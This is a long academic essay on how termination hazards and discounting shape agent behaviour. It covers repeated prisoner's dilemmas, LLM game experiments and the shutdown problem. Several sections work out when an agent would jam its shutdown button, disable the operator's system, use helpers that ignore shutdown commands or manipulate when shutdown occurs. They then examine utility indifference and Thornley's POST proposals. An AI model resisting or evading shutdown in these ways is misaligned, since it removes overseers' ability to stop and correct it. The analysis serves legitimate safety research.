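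Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, observed this kind of confusion in trained agents. In a task of balancing a pendulum for up to 1,000 steps, an agent that could see the remaining time learned that its value declined towards the end, while an agent that could not see it learned only a constant estimate. Pardo and colleagues also note that the hazard such an agent perceives depends on what it does. If it stays in its starting state for a whole run of T steps, it perceives a 1/T chance of termination there, but if it always leaves at once, it perceives none.

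Their "Last Moment" problem shows how this ignorance can reduce an agent's reward. The agent earns nothing while it stays put. It can jump once for a reward of 1, but then loses 1 at every remaining step. If a run lasts ten steps, an agent with a clock waits for nine, jumps on the tenth and gets 1. Without a clock, the agent does best never to jump, and gets 0.

A related puzzle in philosophy and economics is the absent-minded driver. In the version in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a driver wants to take the second of infinitely many identical motorway exits, but can't remember passing any. The best policy is to turn off with probability 1/2 at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. A driver who could count exits would always succeed.

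The two kinds of agent differ in whether they would benefit from a clock. If the hazard is known and constant, and the situation is otherwise the same at every date, an agent gains nothing from a clock because none of its choices depend on the time. The driver and the agent in the Last Moment problem would both gain a great deal from one. They act the same at every date only because they lack information they would use if they had it.

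An agent with a good memory may still be unable to tell how much time has passed. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* describes agents that remember, in order, every situation they have been in, but can't tell how long each one lasted.

The distinction matters for agents built on language models because developers decide what information about time these agents receive. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often failed to account for the real time that had passed between messages. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that models had some awareness of passing time, which varied with their size and reasoning ability. *ChronoState* (2026) studies a design that supplies elapsed time to a language model through a separate hidden input. If such an agent behaves the same early and late in its run, that is weak evidence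 of a constant hazard unless the agent could tell how much time had passed.

### Does rationality require stationarity?

Halevy's proposition implies that an agent that is both time consistent and stationary must also be time invariant. So if rationality required both, it would also require the agent to ignore how long it had run. There is some case for treating time consistency as a requirement of rationality, but the case for stationarity is much weaker.

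Schwarz argues in *Time consistency and stationarity* that stationarity has "no descriptive or normative plausibility". Suppose you like an occasional glass of wine but not two days running. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so you would like one today. You also know you will have wine in nine days, so you would rather not have any the day after. Postponing the options by ten days reverses your preference, which violates stationarity, but you and your future self agree about whether to drink wine on day ten.

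Time invariance also fails here, because when day ten comes you will not want wine "today". Schwarz concludes that Halevy's definitions tacitly assume that the value of a reward doesn't depend on what comes before or after it, but Halevy explicitly denies assuming this. The dispute makes little difference for the transcriber, because an agent that maximises a sum of rewards values each reward separately. If the designers wanted to penalise two botched letters in a row, they could include the previous letter in the state.

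Time invariance is also open to doubt because a decision-maker can have a good reason to take account of how much time has passed. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, imagine a planner who divides an inheritance equally between twin sisters aged 60. Ada is impatient and spends most of her share, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who came back ten years later would divide what was left equally again, taking money from Bertha to give to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair. They prove that a planner who gives weight to people with different discount factors can be time consistent or time invariant, but not both. They question time invariance in decisions for groups, and don't argue that an individual's preferences should be non-stationary.

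Defenders of exponential discounting have tried to derive stationarity from more attractive principles. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender (2018) builds what he considers the best such case, from a ban on arbitrary preferences and an argument that other discounters do worse by their own standards. He rejects it and concludes that non-exponential discounting is often rational. In *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, Callender (2023) concedes that stationarity has little appeal on its own, but derives it from two premises suggested by temporal neutrality, roughly the view that the timing of a benefit doesn't matter in itself. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene replies to Callender (2018) that people who accept temporal neutrality should reject discounting for delay altogether, which means setting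 γ = 1.

Even if one of these derivations succeeds, it supports only exponential discounting for delay itself. It does not restrict the survival function, which depends on the agent's circumstances. A perfectly patient agent that knows its hazard is rising should therefore still choose differently at step 100 than at step 1.

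## Why indifference to elapsed time is not indifference to shutdown

A known, constant hazard makes the transcriber indifferent to how long it has run. It is tempting to conclude that the transcriber would also be indifferent to its operator switching it off. The argument has three steps:

1. As long as the agent is running, its prospects are the same at every age.
2. So the agent gains nothing by lasting longer.
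3. So the agent has no reason to resist shutdown.

Step 1 is true, but step 2 relies on an ambiguity in "lasting longer". If the phrase means being older, the agent gains nothing, because its value is V at every age. But if it means staying on instead of being shut down, the agent gains V, because being off is worth nothing. Step 3 would follow only if V were zero.

The same mistake is easy to spot in Blanchard's model. A thousand-year-old has the same remaining life expectancy as a newborn, so such a person still has years to lose and a reason to be careful when crossing the road.

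If anything, step 1 supports the opposite conclusion. Because V never declines, the transcriber loses as much from a shutdown at the thousandth letter as at the first. An agent with a deadline after 100 letters has less and less to lose, and with one letter to go it would give up very little to prevent a shutdown. The deadline makes the agent sensitive to elapsed time and also brings it closer to shutdown indifference as the end approaches.

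The transcriber never resists shutdown as long as its hazard is exogenous, but only because none of its actions would change that hazard. An agent in this position behaves the same whether it would give up nothing or a great deal to eliminate the hazard. To find out how much it would give up, we have to give it a way to eliminate the hazard.

### What it is worth to abolish the hazard

Suppose the transcriber earns 1 per letter and has a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Its value is V = 1/(1 − 0.99(1−h)), which is 100 with no hazard, about 50 at a hazard of 1% and about 9 at 10%. A higher hazard therefore increases the agent's gain from abolishing the hazard, because its present value is further below 100. But it also reduces the agent's loss from any one shutdown, because the future it would lose is worth less.

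Now suppose the transcriber can disable the operator's system, but the job takes 20 steps. It copies no letters during those steps, and the system can still shut it down until the job is finished. Once it is finished, the agent faces no hazard and its future is worth 100. At the outset the job is therefore worth

100 × β^20, where β = 0.99(1−h),

and the agent should start it only if this exceeds V. The table gives the results for four hazards. The loss from a shutdown is γV, since the agent has just collected the current step's reward and forfeits only what comes after.

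| Hazard per step | Value V of copying under the hazard | Gain if the hazard vanished at once | Loss from a shutdown now | Value of the 20-step job | Does the job pay? | Longest job that would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 9 | 90 | 80 | No | 8 steps |
| 1% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 67 | Yes | 34 steps |
| 10% | 9.2 | 91 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Yes | 20 steps |
| 20% | 4.8 | 95 | 4.8 | 0.9 | No | 13 steps |

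At a hazard of 0.1%, the agent has little to gain from the job, and it would lose more by not copying for 20 steps than it loses to the hazard. At 20%, it has much to gain but only about a 1% chance of surviving long enough to finish. The job is worthwhile at hazards between roughly 0.3% and 10.6%. An operator could discourage it by moving the hazard below or above this range, or by making the system slower to disable. With γ = 0.99, no constant hazard makes a job of 37 steps or more worthwhile.

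That last result depends on the agent's impatience. A perfectly patient agent assigns infinite value to running forever with no risk of shutdown, so disabling the switch is worth attempting however long it takes, as long as the agent has some chance of finishing. An operator who doesn't know how patient an agent is therefore can't rely on the switch being slow to disable.

The comparison between 100β^20 and V doesn't depend on elapsed time. If the job is worth doing at the thousandth letter, it was already worth doing at the first, and an agent that had the option all along would have started then. So a long record of leaving the system alone is some evidence that the job isn't worth doing, provided that the agent knew about the option throughout and nothing else has changed. If the agent discovers the option only at the thousandth letter, its good behaviour over the previous 999 is no evidence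 about what it will do next.

The value of preventing a shutdown also depends on whether the agent knows when it will come. Cancelling a single draw before learning its outcome would be worth hγV to the transcriber, which is about half a letter at a hazard of 1% and less than one letter at any hazard. But if the transcriber learned that the draw had resulted in shutdown and could still block it, blocking it would be worth 50 letters at the 1% hazard. An operator who gives an agent notice of its shutdown therefore gives it a much stronger reason to act at that moment than the background hazard does.

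The option to disable the switch also distinguishes two agents that would make the same choices if they couldn't affect the hazard. One has γ = 0.99 and a 1% hazard, and the other has γ = 0.9801 and no hazard. Both value copying at about 50. For the second agent, the 20-step job would only delay copying, so it values the job at about 34 and keeps copying. The first agent values the job at 67 and starts disabling the switch. Short-sighted behaviour is therefore poor evidence that an agent will leave its off switch alone, since the risk of shutdown may be what makes it short-sighted.

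### How the sign of the reward matters

The transcriber resists shutdown because its rewards are positive. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that whether an agent avoids death can depend on the sign of its rewards. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, and a simpler version that knows its environment from the start. The probabilities these agents assign to what they will perceive next may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance of death, after which the agent perceives nothing and takes no more actions. This matches shutdown as defined here.

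Their Theorem 5 shows that each policy has the same value whether death is modelled this way or as a state the agent can never leave, with a reward of zero at every later step. The values match because the extra terms in the sum are all zero. Death therefore has an implicit reward of zero, even if the designers never chose one.

Theorems 7 and 8 follow almost immediately, and both concern the agent that knows its environment, in situations where at least one action has nonzero value. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action certain to kill it immediately, because that action is worth zero and some other action is worth more. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available, because zero is then the highest possible value.

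If a policy can affect how long an agent runs, adding a constant c to the reward at every step rewards the agent for running longer. Designers might not expect this, because adding a constant to every reward usually makes no difference. When an agent runs forever whatever it does, the extra c adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every policy, and the ranking stays the same.

Suppose a transcriber copies 90% of its letters correctly, with γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01. If it gets 1 for a correct letter and 0 for a wrong one, V is about 45. If it gets 0 for a correct letter and −1 for a wrong one, V is about −5. Both scoring rules favour careful copying by the same margin, and they lead to the same behaviour as long as the agent can't affect its hazard. But an agent scored the first way would give up some reward to prevent a shutdown, while one scored the second way would give up some to cause one.

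Theorems 7 and 8 cover only certain death, but an agent may accept some risk of shutdown for a large enough reward. At a hazard of 1%, one extra percentage point of risk on a single draw lowers the positively scored transcriber's value by a little under half a letter. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with γ = 1/2 and two actions. One action is safe and gives a reward of 1, while the other gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the run before the reward arrives. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3. If both rewards are made negative, the values become −1 and −2/3, so the agent prefers the action with the larger penalty because it is likely to end the run sooner. With positive rewards, the agent would choose the dangerous action if it collected each reward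 before the draw, as the transcriber does, because that action would then be worth 4/3.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether AIXI's missing probability represents death. They find it equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match an actual chance of death. Their objection concerns how to interpret AIXI's beliefs, including the result that AIXI grows more confident of its safety the longer it survives. The objection doesn't affect the transcriber, because its rewards stop at shutdown by definition.

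Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safeguard, because an agent that preferred death would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself. They admit that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. Soares and colleagues model the danger with an agent that gets one payoff if its programmers press a shutdown button and it complies, and another if they don't press it. They prove that the agent will give up some payoff to make a press less likely if the payoff for shutdown is too low, or more likely if it is too high. In the second case, an agent that can't reach the button might do deliberate harm to get someone else to press it.

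A scoring rule could in principle put the agent between these cases. If the transcriber gets 1 for a correct letter and −9 for a botched one, its average reward at 90% accuracy is zero, so V is zero and it has nothing to gain from causing or preventing shutdown. But if its accuracy rises to 95%, V rises to about 25 and it resists shutdown. If it expects to copy a long run of faded letters at 85% accuracy, V is about −25 and it would rather stop. The balance holds only at 90% accuracy. Armstrong's method of utility indifference tries to maintain it by adjusting the payoff for shutdown.

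### Cooperation without a known last step

One advantage of a constant hazard for an overseer is that the agent never reaches a step it knows to be its last. An overseer can often influence an agent by promising future reward or threatening to withhold it, but this has no effect on an agent that knows it has no future.

Game theorists study the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the transcriber's case, the agent could cooperate by copying honestly or defect by inventing text for the illegible passages, while the operator could cooperate by giving the agent full access to the archive or defect by restricting its access. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets S. If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. Because T > R > P > S, each player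 does better in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. The threat of retaliation in the last round can't deter anyone in the round before, because both players will defect in the last round regardless. The same reasoning applies to the round before that, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this *backward induction*. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* applies it to a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one market after another. The store can't scare off later competitors by fighting the early ones, because everyone knows it will come to terms with the last one, and therefore with the one before, and eventually with all of them. This conclusion, the chainstore paradox, goes back to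 Selten in 1978.

With a constant hazard, the reasoning has no last round to start from. Suppose the operator follows a strategy known as Grim Trigger, which means cooperating until the agent defects once and defecting forever after. An agent that always cooperates gets R at every step, worth R/(1−β). An agent that defects now gets T once and then P at every later step, worth T + βP/(1−β). Cooperation is at least as good if

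β ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The numerator is what the agent gains by defecting once, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls, from T to P, once the operator stops cooperating. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, use these payoffs, shown here for the agent:

| | Operator cooperates | Operator defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 75 | 15 |
| Agent defects | 120 | 30 |

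The threshold is (120−75)/(120−30) = 0.5, so a perfectly patient agent should cooperate if the hazard is at most 50%. At a hazard of 30%, cooperating is worth 250 and defecting 190. At 70%, cooperating is worth about 107 and defecting about 133.

Duffy and colleagues point out that the comparison is the same in every round because the hazard is constant. If cooperation is best in round 1, it is also best in round 1,000, so the agent never gains by switching. This indifference to elapsed time helps the operator here. If the agent knew which round was last, its best strategy against the same Grim Trigger opponent would be to cooperate until that round and then defect. Cooperation unravels completely only if the other player anticipates this and reasons the same way.

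Under the formula, a low hazard makes cooperation possible between two players who are both free to choose, but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every hazard, because a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than to defect too.

### Experiments with random endings

Roth and Murnighan first tested this in 1978 by having people play a prisoner's dilemma that might end after any round. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) reports that the study had 121 subjects, and that 19% cooperated in the first round when the game had an 89.5% chance of ending after each round, 30% when the chance was 50%, and 36% when it was 10.5%. The trend fits the theory, but a 1983 follow-up by Murnighan and Roth, with 252 subjects, found rates of 18%, 37% and 29% for the same three chances.

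The design had some weaknesses. Subjects were playing against the experimenter, who in the 1978 study followed *tit for tat*, cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. Subjects knew that their opponent was programmed but not what strategy it used. Their pay also did not rise in proportion to the points they earned. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) explain in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that the best player won a prize instead, and that subjects played only one repeated game under each condition, so they had little chance to learn.

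Dal Bó's own experiment corrected these problems. He recruited 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played each other anonymously through computers and earned a dollar for every 200 points. No two students met in more than one game. In half the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. The chance of ending was 100%, 50% or 25%, so games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, the games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, and the players knew this. The comparison separates the effect of an uncertain ending from the effect of expecting more rounds.

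Dal Bó found that players cooperated 9% of the time in one-round games, 27% when each round had a 50% chance of being the last, and 38% when that chance was 25%. These figures leave out the first three games under each condition, when players were still learning. The table compares the 25% condition with games of exactly four rounds.

| Share of players cooperating | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
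|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of ending after each round | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

Both groups expected four rounds at the start, but players who knew the length already cooperated less in the first round. By the fourth and last round, they cooperated at about the same rate as in one-round games. Cooperation fell more slowly in the games with random endings, and Dal Bó attributes part of that fall to players punishing earlier defections.

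He also tested the threshold with two sets of payoffs. Both had T = 100 and S = 10, but the first had R = 65 and P = 35, and the second had R = 75 and P = 45. The formula gives thresholds of about 0.54 and 0.45, so a 50% chance of ending should allow steady mutual cooperation only with the second set. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. Cooperation rose as the formula predicts, but most players didn't manage to cooperate even when cooperation was an equilibrium.

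Experience makes the effect of the hazard much larger. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 studies with 2,415 subjects to estimate cooperation under Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. In a player's first repeated game, reducing the chance of ending from 89.5% to 10.5% would raise first-round cooperation only from 49% to 62%. In the fifteenth game, the same reduction would raise it from 20% to 81%. In games with a known last round, by contrast, Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that players defected earlier as they gained experience.

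However, people don't always act as if a constant chance of ending is constant. Duffy and colleagues had subjects play against a computer and told them it used Grim Trigger, so nobody had to guess what the other player would do. In the university laboratory, first-round cooperation rose from 10% when the game had a 90% chance of ending after each round to 76% when it had a 30% chance. But many players who started by cooperating later defected in a round they guessed would be the last. They did this more as they gained experience, although the chance of ending never changed. Depending on the group, only 1% to 3% of subjects followed the best strategy throughout. A constant hazard therefore removes the known last step only if the agent believes the hazard is constant.

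### Random endings and language models

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated Dal Bó's design with six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Like people, the models cooperated more when the game ended at random. They cooperated 38% of the time at both a 50% and a 25% chance of ending, compared with 21% and 24% in games of exactly two and four rounds. But much of this difference seems to come from the wording of the prompt. In games that were certain to end after one round, the models cooperated 33% of the time when the prompt described a zero chance of continuing, but only 16% when it simply described a one-round game, even though the incentives were the same.

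*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports something similar for the Qwen 2.5 family in a game where players contribute to a shared pot. The models contributed more when the game had an indefinite length than when it had a fixed one, but they kept contributing even in a round explicitly described as the last. They responded to the kind of ending without adjusting to what it implied for the current round.

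Other models do seem to reason about the last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games with a known length of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Hiding the last round would be most useful with a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which stopped cooperating once the other player could no longer retaliate. GPT-5 Nano may have followed backward induction to the first round, or it may simply defect in any such game. A test with a random ending would help distinguish these explanations.

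Models also mention the hazard when they explain their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round and collected almost 32,000 such explanations. In one, a Gemini model gave this as part of its reason for defecting: "there's a 25% chance the game ends after each round". With the payoffs used (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), cooperating with a Grim Trigger opponent is worthwhile as long as that chance is no higher than 50%. The model therefore either gave the hazard too much weight or defected because its opponent had defected earlier.

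### When the agent can remove the hazard

None of the players in these games could change the hazard. If an agent can, the same threat may no longer be enough to keep it honest.

This example reuses the payoffs from Duffy and colleagues, with an agent whose discount factor is 0.99 and an operator who plays Grim Trigger. The threshold of 0.5 now applies to β = 0.99(1−h), so the threat of losing the operator's cooperation deters ordinary cheating at any hazard up to about 49%. At a hazard of 10%, honest work is worth about 688 and cheating about 365.

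Now suppose the agent can disable the shutdown system in a single step. The operator treats this as a defection, so the agent gets 120 once and 30 at every step after that. Shutdown can no longer cut off these later payments, so together they are worth 0.99 × 30/0.01 = 2,970, and the whole plan is worth 3,090. That is more than four times the value of honest work at a 10% hazard, even though the operator has carried out the full threat.

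Honest work is worth more than 3,090 only if the hazard is below about 1.4%. Between 1.4% and 49%, the agent would never invent text while the system was in place, but it would disable the system at the first opportunity. An operator who judged the agent by its transcriptions would see nothing wrong. If the agent were perfectly patient, the threat would fail at every hazard above zero, because even 30 per step adds up to an infinite total if nothing can stop the agent.

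A harsher punishment would change this. If the operator could cut the agent's reward to zero after it disabled the system, the plan would be worth only 120, and the agent would leave the system alone at a hazard of 10%. But the operator would need a way to withhold reward that the agent couldn't also disable.

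## Proposals that make an agent indifferent to shutdown

An operator who can't punish an agent for disabling its off switch could instead try to build an agent that gains nothing by disabling it. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, compensates the agent for any value it would lose by being shut down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training the agent to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Both proposals aim for an agent that chooses as if its conduct didn't affect the hazard of shutdown, and neither requires that hazard to be constant.

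### Compensating the agent for shutdown

In the version of utility indifference that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action a, sees whether its programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts once more. The designers supply two utility functions. U_N scores the agent's normal work, and U_S rewards it for shutting down properly. The agent maximises the expected value of U, where

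U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody presses it,

and the compensating term is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The term adds what the agent would have expected to earn without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. It also subtracts what the agent expects to earn by shutting down, so the agent has no reason to cause a press.

Suppose the transcriber expects to copy 50 letters if nobody presses the button, and gets 10 for shutting down properly if somebody does. It can jam the button, which takes as much time as copying five letters and cuts the chance of a press from 40% to 5%.

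| | Leave the button alone | Jam the button |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a press | 40% | 5% |
| Payoff without a press | 50 | 45 |
| Payoff after a press, without compensation | 10 | 10 |
| Expected utility without compensation | 34 | 43.25 |
| Compensating term f | 40 | 35 |
| Payoff after a press, with compensation | 50 | 45 |
| Expected utility with compensation | 50 | 45 |

Without compensation, the agent jams the button. Compensation makes a press and no press worth the same to the agent, so the chance of a press doesn't affect its choice and only the five lost letters matter. If somebody presses the button, f no longer depends on anything the agent can do. The agent then compares 10 for shutting down with, say, 0 for carrying on, and shuts down.

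Soares and colleagues prove that a compensated agent won't give up any normal utility to change the chance that someone presses the button. Until it learns whether anyone has pressed it, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises U_N and believes nobody will press it.

A longer run needs a separate compensating term for every possible history. The effect is easiest to see for an agent with a steady reward r. Without compensation, a shutdown is worth nothing, so V = r + γ[(1−h)V + h × 0]. Compensation replaces the zero with V:

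V = r + γ[(1−h)V + hV] = r + γV.

The hazard cancels, and would do so even if it changed from step to step. A compensated agent with a fixed γ is therefore indifferent to elapsed time under any hazard, as long as its situation is otherwise the same.

A compensated agent also plans badly. Thornley points out that such agents make long-term investments even when shutdown will almost certainly come before the investments pay off. With γ = 0.99 and a 10% chance of shutdown at each step, an ordinary agent would spend at most three steps setting up the text-recognition tool that raises the transcriber's output by half. A compensated agent would spend up to 40, although it has only about a 1.5% chance of surviving that long.

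### What compensation fails to protect

A compensated agent has no reason to keep its own off switch working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control the machinery on a building site. It wouldn't accept any inconvenience to make the machinery obey shutdown commands.

A penalty in U_S doesn't deter the agent from using a helper that ignores shutdown commands. Suppose the transcriber can delegate work to a helper program. It expects to copy 50 letters with a helper that stops on command and 50.1 with one that ignores commands. The designers set U_S to −1,000 if any helper keeps running after the button is pressed. For the helper that ignores commands, the compensation f is then 50.1 + 1,000 = 1,050.1, so the payoff after a press is −1,000 + 1,050.1 = 50.1. The compensation cancels the whole penalty, so the agent still chooses that helper to gain an expected 0.1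 letters.

The agent can also gain by controlling when the button is pressed, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. In their example, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it just watches. But it can build an arm that presses the button on tails. Then the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and compensation makes a press worth 10 as well.

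A constant chance of shutdown would not prevent this. Suppose the button already had a 50% chance of being pressed, independent of the coin. If the agent rewired it to respond to tails, the chance would still be 50%, but the agent's expected utility would double. To prevent such rewiring, the designers would have to stop the agent from affecting which circumstances lead to a press, as well as how often the button is pressed.

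A fixed payoff for shutdown would avoid the refund problem, but it would have to be close to the value of carrying on. The less the agent gives up by manipulating the button, the closer the payoff has to be. In the example with the jammed button, where jamming means giving up five letters, a fixed payoff of at least 36.4 would make the agent leave the button alone. If jamming meant giving up only one letter, the payoff would have to be at least 47.3.

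### Why indifference is fragile

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that explain this difficulty without assuming that the agent maximises a utility function.

The First Theorem applies when the agent's actions affect only the chance that someone presses the button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it reliably tries to prevent a press, and if it has the opposite preference, it tries to cause one. The main assumption is that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y. The theorem also assumes, among other things, that the agent looks at least one step ahead and has no objection to manipulating the button as such.

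The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. It assumes that the agent's preferences are *transitive* (if it ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z) and *complete* (for any two options, it either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal). It also assumes that the ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available. Under these assumptions, any improvement to one of two equally ranked options breaks the tie.

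In Thornley's example, an agent discovers from zero to five facts in a run that may be short or long. Among runs of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down. For instance, if it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it prefers a long run with three facts to either.

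By the Third Theorem, the more patient such an agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to influence a later shutdown. Suppose the transcriber would give up five letters now to copy ten at the next step, and regards a shutdown at that step as no better or worse than copying nothing. By transitivity, it would also give up five letters now to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from copying those ten. Patience here means γ, which a constant hazard leaves unchanged even though it makes the agent look more short-sighted.

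To be sure that an agent won't manipulate the button, its designers must make it violate at least one of the assumptions. Thornley notes that Armstrong's agents rank options differently depending on what else is available. Suppose the compensation for shutdown equals the value of the best available alternative. If the only alternative is a run worth 1, the agent ranks shutdown and that run equally. If a run worth 2 also becomes available, shutdown ties with the new run, so the agent prefers shutdown to the run worth 1. Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness instead.

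### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley says an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. A *trajectory* is a possible run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent satisfies *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

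An agent can lack a preference in this sense between two options without ranking them equally. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No single score for each flavour could represent these choices. A bad enough addition to the mint might still make this person prefer pistachio. But for a POST agent, making a run better or worse, by any amount, never creates a preference between it and a run of a different length.

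Thornley argues that this does not imply that the agent would toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown, because agents in the real world choose between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over runs. A competent agent never assigns zero probability to any length of run, because an agent that updates by conditioning could never correct that mistake. Resisting and allowing shutdown therefore both leave every length possible and differ only in the probabilities.

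For such choices, Thornley derives a condition called *Neutrality*. Under this condition, the agent always chooses lottery X over lottery Y if X is at least as good given each possible length and better given at least one. The derivation assumes that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to make some of them more likely. For example, someone who likes all the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally wouldn't bribe the owner to bias the spin.

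In Thornley's example, a misaligned agent wants only to make paperclips and realises that people intend to shut it down. It would give up one paperclip now by resisting, but resisting would probably keep it running for another step.

| | Chance that the run lasts one step | Paperclips in that case | Chance that it lasts two steps | Paperclips in that case | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
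| Allow | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the run lasts one step, and 3 instead of 2 if it lasts two. Thornley argues that resisting nearly always leaves an agent worse off at each run length in this way, because it uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal.

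### The formula for Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't settle a choice in which one option is better at some lengths and worse at others. Thornley therefore adds further conditions, including transitivity, and derives a stronger rule called *Neutrality+*. Let X and Y be lotteries that give positive probability to the same finite set L of lengths. The agent always chooses X over Y if

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

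where both sums run over every length l in L. X_l is what X offers given that the run has length l, and u_l(X_l) is the expected utility of that. With paperclips as utility, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by p(l | X), the probability of length l if the agent chooses X. Neutrality+ leaves this factor out, so the agent doesn't value an option more for making a long run more likely.

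Thornley describes such an agent as behaving like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect its chance of shutdown at each moment. The agent chooses this way even if it knows that it could disable the switch. In the terms used for the transcriber, it treats an endogenous hazard as if it were exogenous. On this description, the agent need not treat the hazard as constant.

### How the weights determine attitudes to elapsed time

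The designers can choose how utility in runs of one length compares with utility in runs of another, even though the formula appears to give every length equal weight. They do this by training the agent to be indifferent between particular gambles. If a dollar counts half as much in runs of length l as in runs of length m, the agent acts as if length l were half as likely as length m. Thornley notes that, with suitable scales, the agent can act as if it faced any probability distribution over lengths.

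We can write these scales as explicit weights w_l and test which of them make the agent indifferent to elapsed time. Suppose the agent is perfectly patient and would get a reward r_t at step t if it were still running, regardless of when the run ends. A run of length l is worth r₁ + … + r_l, so the weighted sum is

Σ w_l × (r₁ + … + r_l) = Σ W_t × r_t,

where the left sum is over lengths l, the right sum is over steps t, and W_t = w_t + w_(t+1) + … is the total weight on runs that last at least t steps. W therefore plays the same role as a survival function.

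Once the agent reaches step k, runs shorter than k steps drop out of the comparison. A reward d steps away then counts W_(k+d)/W_k times as much as a reward now. This ratio is the same for every k only if W is geometric. So the agent is time invariant if and only if its weights are proportional to h(1−h)^(l−1) for some h.

The geometric pattern has to continue indefinitely, because a longest possible run would act like a deadline. Thornley's theorem covers only finite sets of lengths, but he notes that carefully chosen scales can handle infinite sets. Geometric weights with h = 1% work here because they give a steady reward of 1 per step a finite total of 100, whereas equal weights on all lengths would make the total infinite.

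An agent that gives equal weight to every length from 1 to 150 acts as if its hazard at step t were 1/(151−t). This hazard rises from 0.7% at step 1 to 2% at step 100 and 100% at step 150. The table compares this agent with others that are also perfectly patient, using the earlier choice between 20 units of reward now and 23 after ten steps.

| Agent | Choice at step 1 | Choice at step 100 | Would give up a letter to halve its hazard for good |
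|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected reward, constant hazard of 1% | 23 | 23 | Yes |
| Maximises expected reward, rising hazard of n × 0.02% | 23 | 20 | Yes |
| Compensated for shutdown, any hazard | 23 | 23 | No |
| Neutrality+, geometric weights with h = 1% | 23 | 23 | No |
| Neutrality+, equal weights on lengths 1 to 150 | 23 | 20 | No |
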